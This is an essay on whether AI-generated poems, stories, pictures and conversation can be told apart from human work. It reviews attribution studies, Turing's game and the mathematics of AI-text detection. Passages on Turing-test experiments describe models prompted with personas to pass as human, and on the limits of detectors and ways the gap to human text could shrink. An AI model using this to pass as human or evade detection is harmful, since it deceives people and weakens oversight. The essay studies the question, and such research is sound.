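# Whether AI output can be indistinguishable from human work, and what the claim assumes about persons

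## The claim and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request, after training on very large collections of human work. People often say that its output, including poems, short stories and pictures of faces, is indistinguishable from human work. This can mean that readers or viewers can't tell which works were made by AI, that the works are as good as human ones, or that the AI itself is much like a human author. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

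*Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 144 students at Japanese universities could tell AI haiku from human ones. Each student read twelve haiku, six generated by a language model and six that had won prizes in haiku contests, and marked each one "human" or "AI". For 24 of the students, the AI haiku came from GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. One of these reads, in English translation, "Frost columns, / in the footprints of zori, / morning light" (zori are Japanese sandals). The 24 students were right in 142 of their 288 verdicts, or 49.3%, about what tossing a coin would achieve. They took the prize-winning poems for human work 75 times out of 144, and GPT-5's 77 times out of 144.

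### What people infer from such a result

The verdicts show only that these readers, given just the poems, could not reliably tell which haiku came from GPT-5. This is the claim about telling human and AI work apart. It always involves an observer, meaning whoever or whatever gives the verdict "human" or "AI", such as a lay reader, an expert, a jury or a program. It also depends on conditions, such as which model produced the work. Students in the same study got 67% right when they read haiku from LLaMA-2, an older and much smaller model.

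Many people go on to infer that the frost haiku is as good as the prize-winner. This is the claim about quality, and it can only be judged against a standard. The students' ratings give it some support, since AI and human haiku received largely similar marks for fluency, poeticness, overall liking and four other qualities. A contest jury might rank them quite differently, and Oddi and colleagues did not submit the GPT-5 haiku to one.

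The boldest inference, the claim about makers, is that whatever produced the frost haiku is the same kind of thing as a poet in the respects that matter.

The frost haiku shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a haiku master reads both poems and finds the frost one a string of stock winter images. The students still cannot tell which poem is which, but by the master's standard the claim about quality is false. A reader who knows the model's habits from hundreds of GPT-5 haiku might pick out the frost poem at once and still think it the better of the two. If a ten-year-old had written it, every reader might be able to tell it from the prize-winner and like it less, even though both poets were human. And if no reader could tell the poems apart and every jury ranked them equal, it would remain open whether whatever produced the frost haiku had ever felt the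 cold.

Readers can fail to tell AI poems from human ones even when a simple rule can sort most of them. In one experiment, readers did slightly worse than chance at separating poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. The computer scientist Ernest Davis re-examined the poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). In the fifty AI poems, Davis found no original thought, metaphor or phrase, with one arguable exception. Davis also found a crude rule that sorts about 88% of the collection correctly. It labels a poem AI-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a run of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. That figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, since Davis framed the rule after seeing the poems, but it also did well on an anthology of 702 human poems, correctly classifying 85% of them.

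In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2026), a psychologist and poet, compared a poem of his own with one by GPT-5. He wrote the 18-line "The Sifter" after hearing a dying prince in a television series talk of searching the ashes of his mistakes for a little happiness, then gave GPT-5 the prince's line as a prompt. The model returned 18 lines of rhymed verse in well under a minute. Holyoak's poem had taken three and a half months and drew on the ruins of his burned house, sea grass he had watched in Sweden and the gaze of his newborn son. Two poets who read both poems without attribution each identified the AI one, which the younger poet called "pretty unoriginal and bland". This is thin evidence, because there was only one pair of poems, two people guessing would both be right one time in four, and Holyoak had a stake in the result. The older poet also remarked that a human could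 have written the weaker poem, so its quality does not show that a machine wrote it. Holyoak's case for a difference between the makers therefore rests mainly on provenance, the record of how each poem came to be, rather than on the lines themselves.

All three claims appear in *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026). Over seven months, the researchers ran a poetry workshop for the model GPT-4, setting it a principle, criticising its drafts and prompting revisions. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged three of its Hebrew poems and three by established poets. They labelled the human poems "human" in 54% of cases and the model's poems "human" in 52%. Tohar and colleagues correctly state that this does not establish equal literary value. But they end by noting that some of the poems refer to themselves and describe emotional dealings between couples or between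 mother and daughter, which they write "further narrows the difference between humans and machines". The poems cannot support this claim about their makers. A model trained on poems in which people say "I" will produce poems containing "I", whether or not the word refers to anyone.

### How the models produce their output

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on large amounts of human writing and computer code to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the model would give the actual next token a higher probability. Further training makes the model better at following instructions. To generate a poem, the software runs the prompt through the network, obtains a probability for every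 possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. According to Holyoak, the words "write a poem" make the model more likely to predict sequences that resemble the poems in its training data, and because many of those rhyme, rhyming words become more probable too.

The model need not pick the most probable token. Oddi and colleagues sampled at random from the more likely tokens, because when they searched for the most probable lines, the output kept reusing phrases from the example haiku in the prompt. A model that generates one token at a time may also still do something like planning. Holyoak describes research on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that candidate rhyme words are already active inside the network at the start of a new line and influence the words leading up to the rhyme.

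Many image generators learn from captioned pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to each picture, and the network learns to estimate and remove it. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, with the prompt guiding each step towards an image that fits it.

In both cases the system is trained to produce output that resembles human work, so resemblance, however close, is weak evidence that the process behind it is like a human one. The outline alone does not show that the process is unlike a human one either, because we can know that a network predicts tokens without knowing what else, if anything, goes on in it.

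### Turing's imitation game

The best-known proposal for judging a machine by whether someone can tell it from a human comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering it from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would turn it into something like an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

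Three people play Turing's imitation game. A is a man, B is a woman, and C, the interrogator, may be of either sex. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must work out from their answers which is the man and which is the woman. The answers are typewritten so that C can't identify the players by voice. A tries to make C choose wrongly, while B tries to help C, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then asks whether C will decide wrongly as often when a machine takes the part of A as when a man and a woman play. He proposes this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" Later in the paper, a man takes the part of B, which brings the game close to what most people now call the Turing test. Scholars still disagree about what the game was meant to show.

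The machine meets the standard if the interrogator, C, is wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman, even if C still does better than guessing. Turing's forecast was similarly modest. He believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

C can also ask questions, which the students with their haiku could not. Turing relied on this in his reply to the neuroscientist Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Jefferson's demand concerned the maker, and Turing answered it by imagining an oral examination rather than by claiming that a good enough sonnet would do. The interrogator asks the sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" might not serve as well as "a summer's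 day", hears that it would not scan, and asks further questions. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep giving answers of that kind. He also argued that anyone who accepted only felt emotion as proof would have no way of knowing that other people think.

### From the game to ordinary talk

Turing applies the word "indistinguishable" to artificial skin. He remarks that no engineer claims to be able to make a material that could pass for human skin, and that there would be little point in dressing a thinking machine in it. The game hides the players' bodies so that physical resemblance will not count.

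The word has since come to describe how the output appears, as experimenters dropped parts of Turing's game. In the early 1970s psychiatrists compared finished transcripts from PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, with transcripts from real patients, and identified about 52% of them correctly. In *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2022) described "indistinguishability of outputs" as the main measure of how well AI systems perform. They attribute this to the lack of a sufficient set of criteria for intelligence, which leaves researchers to rely on rough tests modelled on Turing's. They add that the likeness leads users to project feelings and knowledge onto a machine, even when they know it is one.

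Researchers disagree about whether a blind reading should be called a Turing test. Tohar and colleagues call theirs a poetry "Turing test", although readers could not question the model. Oddi and colleagues reject the label for their haiku task because they do not consider failure to tell AI poems from human ones evidence of creativity.

The wording is looser outside the laboratory. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article of January 2025, describes generated faces as nearly impossible to distinguish from photographs of real ones, and gives this as an example of a narrowing gap between AI and human ability. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports only that a new study suggests people may not be very good at telling the two apart. *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026),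 from the German news agency dpa, has a headline about stories, but its first sentence describes people as "increasingly incapable of distinguishing artificial intelligence from themselves". That sentence replaces the stories with people, although a reader who misattributes a short story has only confused two texts and has not mistaken a program for a human being, let alone for himself.

### Persons and authors

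How much is wrong with that slide depends partly on what "person" means. In everyday speech, the word often means just a living human organism. In ethics, it usually means a being with an inner life and a point of view, to whom others owe respect and who can bear responsibility. The same individuals usually fit both descriptions, but they need not. A thinking, feeling visitor from another planet would be a person in the ethical sense without being human, and philosophers dispute whether a human being who has permanently lost consciousness is still a person in that sense. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, for instance to own property or to sue. The company OpenAI is a legal person, though it has no inner life of its own, while its model GPT-5 is not a legal person.

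The claim about makers depends on the ethical sense of "person", so the word is best kept for that sense. Nobody thinks GPT-5 is an organism, and a legislature could make it a legal person without changing how it produces haiku. Jefferson was asking for a person in the ethical sense when he asked for felt emotions. Holyoak denies that AI systems are persons in this sense because he holds that they have no emotions to communicate and no self to express. His experiment did not test this, since his two experts saw only the poems.

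An author is whoever gets the credit for a work and answers for it. The author need not have written the words. When a ghostwriter writes a book, the person named on the cover takes the praise and the complaints. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rely on the responsibility part of this definition when they observe that humans are responsible for what they write, and that a newspaper article from an AI system will not carry the trust or accountability of a journalist's.

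Credit for a work can also be separate from answering for it, as it was with the poems from the GPT-4 workshop. A commercial publisher released them as a book under the name Naomi Efron, which the model had supplied when the researchers prompted it to choose a name. Two of the researchers had trained the model, and the publisher's editor removed a few poems and changed the order. Tohar and colleagues describe the model as the collection's author. Naomi Efron has received the credit, but any complaint that a poem copied or defamed somebody would have to go to the researchers or the publisher.

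## What "indistinguishable" means: which observer, which humans, how many samples

The claim about telling works apart is usually stated too incompletely to be true or false, though it looks the easiest of the three to test. A testable version of "AI haiku are indistinguishable from human haiku" would have to specify the observer, the time and tools the observer may use, the human works in the comparison, the number of works the observer sees, and the error rate that counts as failure.

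### The parts of a full statement

The philosopher Timothy Williamson (1990), in *Identity and Discrimination*, defines two things as indiscriminable for a person at a given time if that person cannot then acquire or use the relevant kind of knowledge that they are distinct. The word "relevant" is needed because people seldom count every method of telling things apart. Someone who tells two wines apart by reading the labels has not shown a discriminating palate. A reader who finds a prize-winning haiku through a search engine learns from the search, not from the poem, that GPT-5 did not write it. Williamson sets no general limit on the methods that may count, and his examples include the senses, statistical techniques, litmus paper and parish records. Anyone who claims that AI output is indistinguishable from human work therefore has to say which methods are allowed.

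Whether an observer can tell two things apart also depends on how they are presented and for how long. *Indiscriminability and the Sameness of Appearance* (Farkas 2006) gives the example of two sticks whose lengths an observer can tell apart up close but not from a distance. Similarly, a reader might not be able to tell whether a model or a person wrote a poem after seeing it for ten seconds, but might be able to after an hour, or after a month of reading the model's other poems.

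Experiments vary in all these respects. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed thirty studies, with observers ranging from two expert poets to 600 online workers and material ranging from restaurant reviews to radiology reports. Ramos did not try to pool the results.

The phrase "human work" leaves open which human works the AI's output is compared with. A model might write verse that nobody can tell from the work of amateurs but that most readers can easily tell from Emily Dickinson's. If the comparison is with one named author, the result depends heavily on whether the readers know that author's habits. Comparing a model's first attempts with prize-winning haiku is a harder test than comparing them with everything people submitted, because a jury chose the winners. When someone also picks or improves the machine's poems, the test partly measures that person's taste. The readers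 of GPT-4's workshop poems, for example, were comparing established poets with a model and its teachers together.

The error rate also needs stating. When half the works are AI-made, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a reader fails to tell them apart by scoring close to 50%. A reader who is wrong 90% of the time can tell the works apart very well but has the labels reversed. Someone has to choose how close to 50% is close enough. The students' 67% accuracy with LLaMA-2's haiku is clearly better than guessing, but even those haiku would count as indistinguishable if Turing's 70% were used as the threshold.

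The number of verdicts limits what a test can show. The students judged GPT-5's haiku with 49.3% accuracy, but with only 288 verdicts, chance alone could move that result by about six percentage points either way, and by more if verdicts from the same student are correlated. Their true accuracy could therefore be 55%, which can matter a great deal over many works.

### Total variation distance

The mathematics of detection starts from a simplified picture. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines two lotteries over all possible texts. The human lottery gives each text x a probability H(x), and the machine lottery gives it a probability M(x). The total variation distance, or TV, between them is

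TV = ½ × the sum of |H(x) − M(x)| over every possible text x.

The total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing each text. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest gap between the two sources in the probability of any property a text can have. If 55% of machine texts and 45% of human ones contain a certain feature, the TV is at least 0.10.

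Suppose an observer sees one text that was equally likely to come from either source. The best strategy is to name the source more likely to produce that text. Schnell shows that the error rate is then ½ × (1 − TV), the lowest possible even for an observer who knows both lotteries perfectly. If the TV is 0, the lotteries are identical and every observer is guessing. If it is 1, the sources have no texts in common, and an observer who knows both lotteries is never wrong.

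Many detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold at which a text is flagged as AI-made. Researchers often summarize such a detector's performance by its AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of machine texts that the detector catches against the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

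Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the machine and human distributions give to any set of texts. The texts a detector flags at a given threshold are one such set, so the share of machine texts flagged can exceed the share of human texts flagged by at most TV. Neither share can exceed 1. These limits mean the area under the detector's ROC curve is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

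| TV | Best possible accuracy on one text | Ceiling on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The ceiling applies to people as well as software, and even the best possible detector may fall short of it. If the 55% feature were the only difference between the sources, the total variation distance would be 0.1 and the best possible AUROC would be 0.55, below the ceiling of 0.595.

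How large the TV must be depends on the purpose of the test. A detector used to accuse people of cheating might have to catch 90% of machine texts while flagging no more than 1% of human ones. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that this requires a TV of at least 0.89. At a TV of 0.5, a curious reader could still be right three times out of four, which is much better than guessing but far too unreliable for a disciplinary hearing.

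### Nobody has measured the distance

Nobody knows the true total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10 to the power of 470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so no collection of samples could reveal how probable each one is. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore sorted the tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared web pages with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The estimated TV fell as the model grew, which they take as support for their view that better models are harder to detect. The support is limited, because grouping tokens can hide differences between two sources but can't create them. The larger models might have come closer to human writing in the pattern of groups while differing from it as much as before in choice of words.

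An observer who can tell AI texts from human ones sets a lower bound on the total variation (TV) distance between the two sources. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) explains that if half the texts come from each source and the observer is right in a share a of cases, the TV distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 75% therefore means a distance of at least 0.5. An observer's failure does not set a matching upper bound, because the observer may be missing a difference that exists.

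The readers' failure with the poems imitating famous poets is by itself compatible with any TV from 0 to 1. But if Davis's rule about rhyme and stanza form also classified 88% of new poems correctly, with half of them written by the model, the TV would have to be at least 0.76. Although these readers could not tell which poems were the model's, the claim that nobody could would then be far from true.

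### Small differences add up

The ceiling of Sadasivan and colleagues applies to a single observation. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that observers often have more than one. For example, someone who wants to know whether a program runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. The paper proves that if the total variation distance (TV) for one sample is above zero, enough independent samples will bring the best detector's AUROC arbitrarily close to 1.

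Suppose 55% of machine texts and 45% of human ones end with a sentence that restates the opening, and the sources differ in no other way. With one text, the best rule is to answer "machine" if it has such an ending and "human" otherwise. This rule is right for 55% of the texts from each source, so its accuracy is 55%.

Now suppose the observer has 100 texts and knows that they all come from the same source. On average, the feature will appear in 55 texts of a machine batch and 45 of a human batch. The counts scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. The best rule is to answer "machine" if the count is above 50, "human" if it is below, and toss a coin at exactly 50. The dividing line is about one standard deviation from either average, so the observer is right about 84% of the time.

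With 400 texts, the feature appears in an average of 220 if they are machine-written and 180 if they are human-written, and the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 10. The dividing line at 200 is two standard deviations from each average, so the observer is right about 98% of the time. Going from 100 texts to 400 made the gap between the averages four times as wide but only doubled the standard deviation. This is why the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², as Chakraborty and colleagues found. If the feature appeared in 52.5% of machine texts and 47.5% of human ones, half the original gap, the observer would need four times as many texts for the same accuracy.

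The calculation assumes independence, meaning that once the source is fixed, finding the feature in one text does not make it more or less likely in the next. Real writing often breaks this assumption. Suppose 45% of people use the feature in everything they write and the rest never do, while 55% of AI accounts always produce it because of their settings and the rest never do. The observer then learns no more from a hundred texts by one account than from the first, and accuracy stays at 55%. Chakraborty and colleagues also treat dependent samples, such as sentences on the same topic, and find that the observer needs more of them.

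The texts must also come from the same source. If half of 400 submissions from unknown writers were machine-made, an editor could count the feature and estimate that share, but would still be right about any one submission only about 55% of the time. A teacher marking one essay from an unfamiliar student is in a similar position. Garland notes that the many-samples theorem gives no useful guarantee for a single document when the total variation distance is small.

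The two theorems are therefore compatible, and they show why a claim of indistinguishability should specify how many works are being compared. Even if nobody can reliably tell one of a model's haiku from a human one, a careful reader might be able to identify the model from a book of its haiku.

Turing's interrogator has a further advantage, because the next question can depend on the last answer. In Schnell's account, each strategy for asking questions gives one set of probabilities for human conversations and another for machine conversations. The interrogator can look for the strategy that makes the TV between them largest. Two sources whose sonnets are hard to tell apart may therefore become easy to tell apart once the interrogator asks about the wording of a line.

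### Why it is not the same as being the same

Being indistinguishable is logically different from being the same, although people often conclude that two indistinguishable things are the same for practical purposes. Sameness is transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Williamson points out that indiscriminability is not transitive, so A can be indiscriminable from B, and B from C, even when A can be told apart from C.

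Suppose a reader notices a difference in average sentence length only when it is at least three words. Essay A, which a student wrote, averages 14 words per sentence. Essay B is the same essay after a language model has edited it, and it averages 16. Essay C, which the model wrote from scratch, averages 18. If the reader has nothing else to go on, they can't tell A from B, or B from C, but can tell A from C. Two essays can therefore be indistinguishable to a reader without being the same in style. If they had to be the same, A would match B and B would match C, so A would match C, which the reader can see is false.

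Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes a long row of rods in which each rod looks as long as its neighbours, although the first is plainly shorter or longer than the last. He explains this by treating the failure to tell two things apart as a gap in the observer's knowledge. If a reader can't tell text A from text B, then for all the reader knows, they have the same sentence length. The same may hold for B and C. But the circumstances in which A matches B need not be the ones in which B matches C, so nothing follows about whether the reader can tell A from C.

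A reader can even use the third essay to learn that the other two differ. If C stands out against A but not against B, the reader might infer that A and B differ in some way. The reader then knows that they are distinct, though not from comparing them directly.

Some philosophers dispute the traditional account as it applies to how things look. *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (Graff, 2001) argues that nothing in our experience reveals this failure of transitivity, and that the usual arguments for it misunderstand continuity or the limits of our ability to tell things apart. The essay example does not depend on that dispute, because it concerns what a reader can find out about sentence lengths, not how the essays look.

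The same is true of the statistical version of the claim. Suppose researchers call two sources indistinguishable when the total variation distance (TV) between them is below 0.1. A model might be 0.08 from a group of gifted amateurs, and the amateurs 0.08 from a group of professional poets, while the model is 0.16 from the professionals, which is above the threshold. So a result about one group of humans doesn't establish the same result for another, even if the two groups are indistinguishable from each other. It is guaranteed to carry over only when the TV is exactly zero, and even then the two sources may produce the same texts equally often by different processes.

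### Whose writing counts as human

In all these formulas, H is the probability distribution that represents human writing. The proofs hold for any H, and Sadasivan and colleagues remark that it could represent one person or a group. Problems arise when someone reads H as human writing in general. Schnell denies that any such single distribution exists. A mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist revising a paragraph and a scientist writing in a second language do not draw their sentences from the same distribution. The distribution of AI text also varies with the model, the prompt and any later editing.

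In practice, H is whatever texts the researchers collected. Chakraborty and colleagues used news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs in their main experiments, so "human" meant mostly edited, factual prose. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) assumes in part of its analysis that a single parameter describes human writing across different prompts.

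Pooling everyone into one H can hide how closely a model matches one person. Suppose ten people write in styles that nobody could confuse, and a model writes exactly like the tenth. The TV between the model and the pooled writing of all ten is 0.9, because nine-tenths of the human texts are in styles the model never uses. The best detector labels everything in the tenth style "machine". If half the texts it sees are the model's, it is right 95% of the time, even though it mislabels everything the tenth person writes.

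Garland applies this reasoning to universities. Earlier theorems, including those of Sadasivan's and Chakraborty's groups, compare one known human distribution with one known machine distribution. A university usually doesn't know how an essay's author writes, so it has to allow for many human distributions, some of which may lie close to the machine's. Suppose that 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of the model's output, and that a detector catches 80% of machine essays. Because a detector's true and false positive rates can differ by no more than the TV, it must also flag at least 75% of the essays those students write themselves. Even if it flags no other students, that is at least 7.5% of all honest essays, or 750 if 10,000 students each hand in one. If the university instead limits the false positive rate to 1% for every student, and the student closest to the model is at a TV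 of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The evidence that some students write so close to a model is indirect. Garland relies partly on high false positive rates for people writing in a second language. Those rates could also come from poor detectors, and by Garland's own reasoning a detector's failure does not prove that the distance is small. The distance also depends on the task. Garland expects most students to write more like the model in a 500-word summary of a set article, and less like it in an essay on personal experience. A haiku leaves a writer even less room than a summary, which may be one reason readers find it so hard to tell human haiku from AI haiku.

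Chakraborty and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from human variety. They argue that because people write so differently from one another, it is hard for a model to match the human distribution exactly, so detection should remain possible. Both arguments can be right, because they compare the model with different things. Its writing could be distinguishable from the pooled writing of all ten people but not from the tenth person's.

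## What readers, viewers and detection software can tell apart

Most people shown a short text or picture without a label do little better than chance at telling whether AI made it. People who regularly write with AI tools do far better, at least on articles, and the best detection software makes almost no mistakes on ordinary chatbot prose. These results are consistent because lay readers can miss differences that are there. The experiments also test different claims, and several of the best known measured how much readers liked the work rather than whether they could tell AI and human work apart.

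### Lay readers and viewers

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the poetry experiments that Davis criticised. One experiment, which *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed, used five poems by human poets and five by a language model. Some of the 696 participants learned who had written the poems. Another 230 rated each poem on fourteen qualities and then guessed who had written it. They gave the AI poems higher ratings than the human ones.

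Porter and Machery suggested that non-expert readers preferred the imitations because they were simpler, and that these readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. In that case, the ratings support the claim about quality only if quality is judged by what a non-expert enjoys on a first reading. A critic like Davis, who cares about original thought or metaphor, has no reason to accept that standard.

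In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten ran the largest test of pictures. It posted fifty, 24 by human artists and 26 from image generators, and asked readers which were which. According to Chen and colleagues, 11,123 people took this AI Art Turing Test, and the median respondent got 60% right. The median would have been 50% if everyone had guessed, so the respondents as a group could see some difference. Any one person with a score of 60% might well have been guessing, since about one guesser in ten would do as well on fifty pictures. The AI pictures were a favourable selection, because people who make AI art had submitted them. The two pictures that respondents most often named as their favourite both came from AI, which is some evidence for the claim about quality, to the extent that popularity measures quality.

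In August 2026, newspapers in several countries reported on a short-story experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports 1,682 participants. The experiment used three stories by human authors and three versions an AI generated from them, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 新京报.

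The abstract of the preprint *Bot or not* describes a first study in which 1,498 adults each read one story. The researchers told half that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI-generated story as better and more absorbing, though they also gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human. Because the researchers named an author to every reader, these ratings of quality don't show whether readers could have identified the AI story unaided. The headline of Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) goes well beyond these findings. The study used only three pairs of stories, and a different choice of originals might have produced a different winner.

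News readers did no better than poetry readers. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on news texts by people and by six language models. Participants' scores for human and machine texts did not differ significantly. This does not show that the scores were equal, particularly with only about two judgments from each person, but it fits the general pattern for short texts and lay readers.

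Seventeen of the thirty studies in Ramos's review cast doubt on whether people could tell AI output from human work better than chance, and six concluded that they could. Szabó and colleagues, for instance, found that 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time. Sarno and colleagues found that 166 adults did worse than chance at picking out AI-generated faces. People did best with voices. All three results for voices were clearly above 50%, compared with three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

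The figure for text probably understates how well readers can identify AI writing. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges instead of the number of verdicts, so a study with few judges could hardly ever count as better than chance. Ten of the text studies had twenty judges or fewer. In Goodman and colleagues' study, two raters read personal statements for a physical therapy programme and identified the AI-generated ones with 97% and 99% accuracy. By Ramos's method, this result is compatible with guessing. These two raters were plainly not guessing, although the method is a fair caution against assuming that others would do as well.

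### Live conversation

In a live conversation the observer can ask questions, as Turing's interrogator could. So far this has not helped lay interrogators much.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people play a three-party game that lasted up to five minutes. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time and then said which was the person. The programs included GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games the two language models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In others they also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

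With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and LLaMA in 56%, compared with 36% and 38% without it. They picked ELIZA in 23% of its games, so most of them were attentive enough to spot a weak program. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds an experiment in which 205 other people talked for fifteen minutes and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. The longer conversations made little difference. Interrogators picked GPT-5, with the same persona, in 59% of its games, LLaMA in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

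Turing forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time, and in these results they were right far less often. Even GPT-4.5 without the persona met the forecast, with interrogators right in 64% of those games.

But a win rate of 73% is not quite a failure to tell the witnesses apart, because an interrogator who always chose the witness that seemed *less* human would have been right in 73% of the games against GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so one of two human witnesses might win just as often. This is a good reply to the objection that the model failed the test by doing too well. It also means that GPT-4.5 resembled one unusually convincing person more than a randomly chosen one, and an interrogator who had met the persona several times might learn to recognise it. The experiment supports a narrow version of the claim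 that AI is indistinguishable from humans, in which the observer is a layperson who meets the model briefly and gets no feedback.

Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the models had learned from a great deal of writing about both. Jones and Bergen note that the strange messages may not have caused the higher accuracy, since better interrogators may have been the ones who sent them. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

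Suspicion also affects how often people detect AI. Ramos's review includes a small experiment by Kober and colleagues in which 21 women chatted with partners who were sometimes human and sometimes AI. The women were right about their partners 85% of the time when the researchers warned them that a partner might be an AI, and 52% of the time without the warning. Most people who meet a program online get no such warning, so laboratory tests may overstate how often they would notice.

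In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system could pass for one particular person. They built it to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's personal messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the system together, and 13 correctly picked the author. In ten further rounds, the interrogator chose between the system and a friend pretending to be the author, and picked the system as the author in seven.

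Neither result differs significantly from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues say, but with so few rounds this means little. Thirteen out of twenty is compatible with a true accuracy from about 43% to 82%. The rules also barred questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which a friend would ask in earnest. Wellyanto and colleagues mention other work in which judges ranked candidate replies by how plausibly they came from a particular person. The imitations failed with that person's acquaintances and did far better with strangers.

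Speech seems to be harder to fake than typing, which fits the review's results for voices. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 73% of spoken dialogues overall and 84% of those between a person and a machine.

### Differences that readers overlook

A lay judge can fail to tell human from machine text because the texts have no usable difference or because the judge overlooks one. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They collected answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and kept only the correct ones. Each of 3,824 online participants then saw a single pair of answers to the same question, one human and one AI. Half had to pick the AI answer and half the human one.

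Zhao and colleagues measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), a score that is zero for guessing and rises as judges get better at telling the answers apart. Participants looking for the AI answer scored 1.36 when it came from GPT-4 and 0.77 when it came from GPT-5. Those looking for the human answer scored 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5. People could therefore still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones, but only barely when they were looking for the human answer. *A moral Turing test* (2026), a study on Google DeepMind's website, reports accuracy above chance but below 75% for short justifications of moral and other choices.

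The answers were much easier to tell apart than these scores suggest. Zhao and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to twelve features of the text, such as length, punctuation, typing errors and redundancy. It identified the human answer in 98% of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of pairs with GPT-5.

That second figure says something about the total variation distance (TV), the measure of how far apart two sources are. Picking the human answer out of a pair is the same task that AUROC measures, so the ceiling that Sadasivan and colleagues proved applies to it. An AUROC of 0.925 is possible only if

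½ + TV − TV²/2 ≥ 0.925,

which requires a TV of at least 0.61. If the model's accuracy holds up on new answers, an ideal observer could therefore classify a single answer correctly at least 80% of the time. The participants' weak performance was mostly their own limitation. It might become the text's limitation under a different prompt, though. Zhao and colleagues did not ask GPT-5 to sound human, and an instruction to leave in a few typing errors could remove part of the gap.

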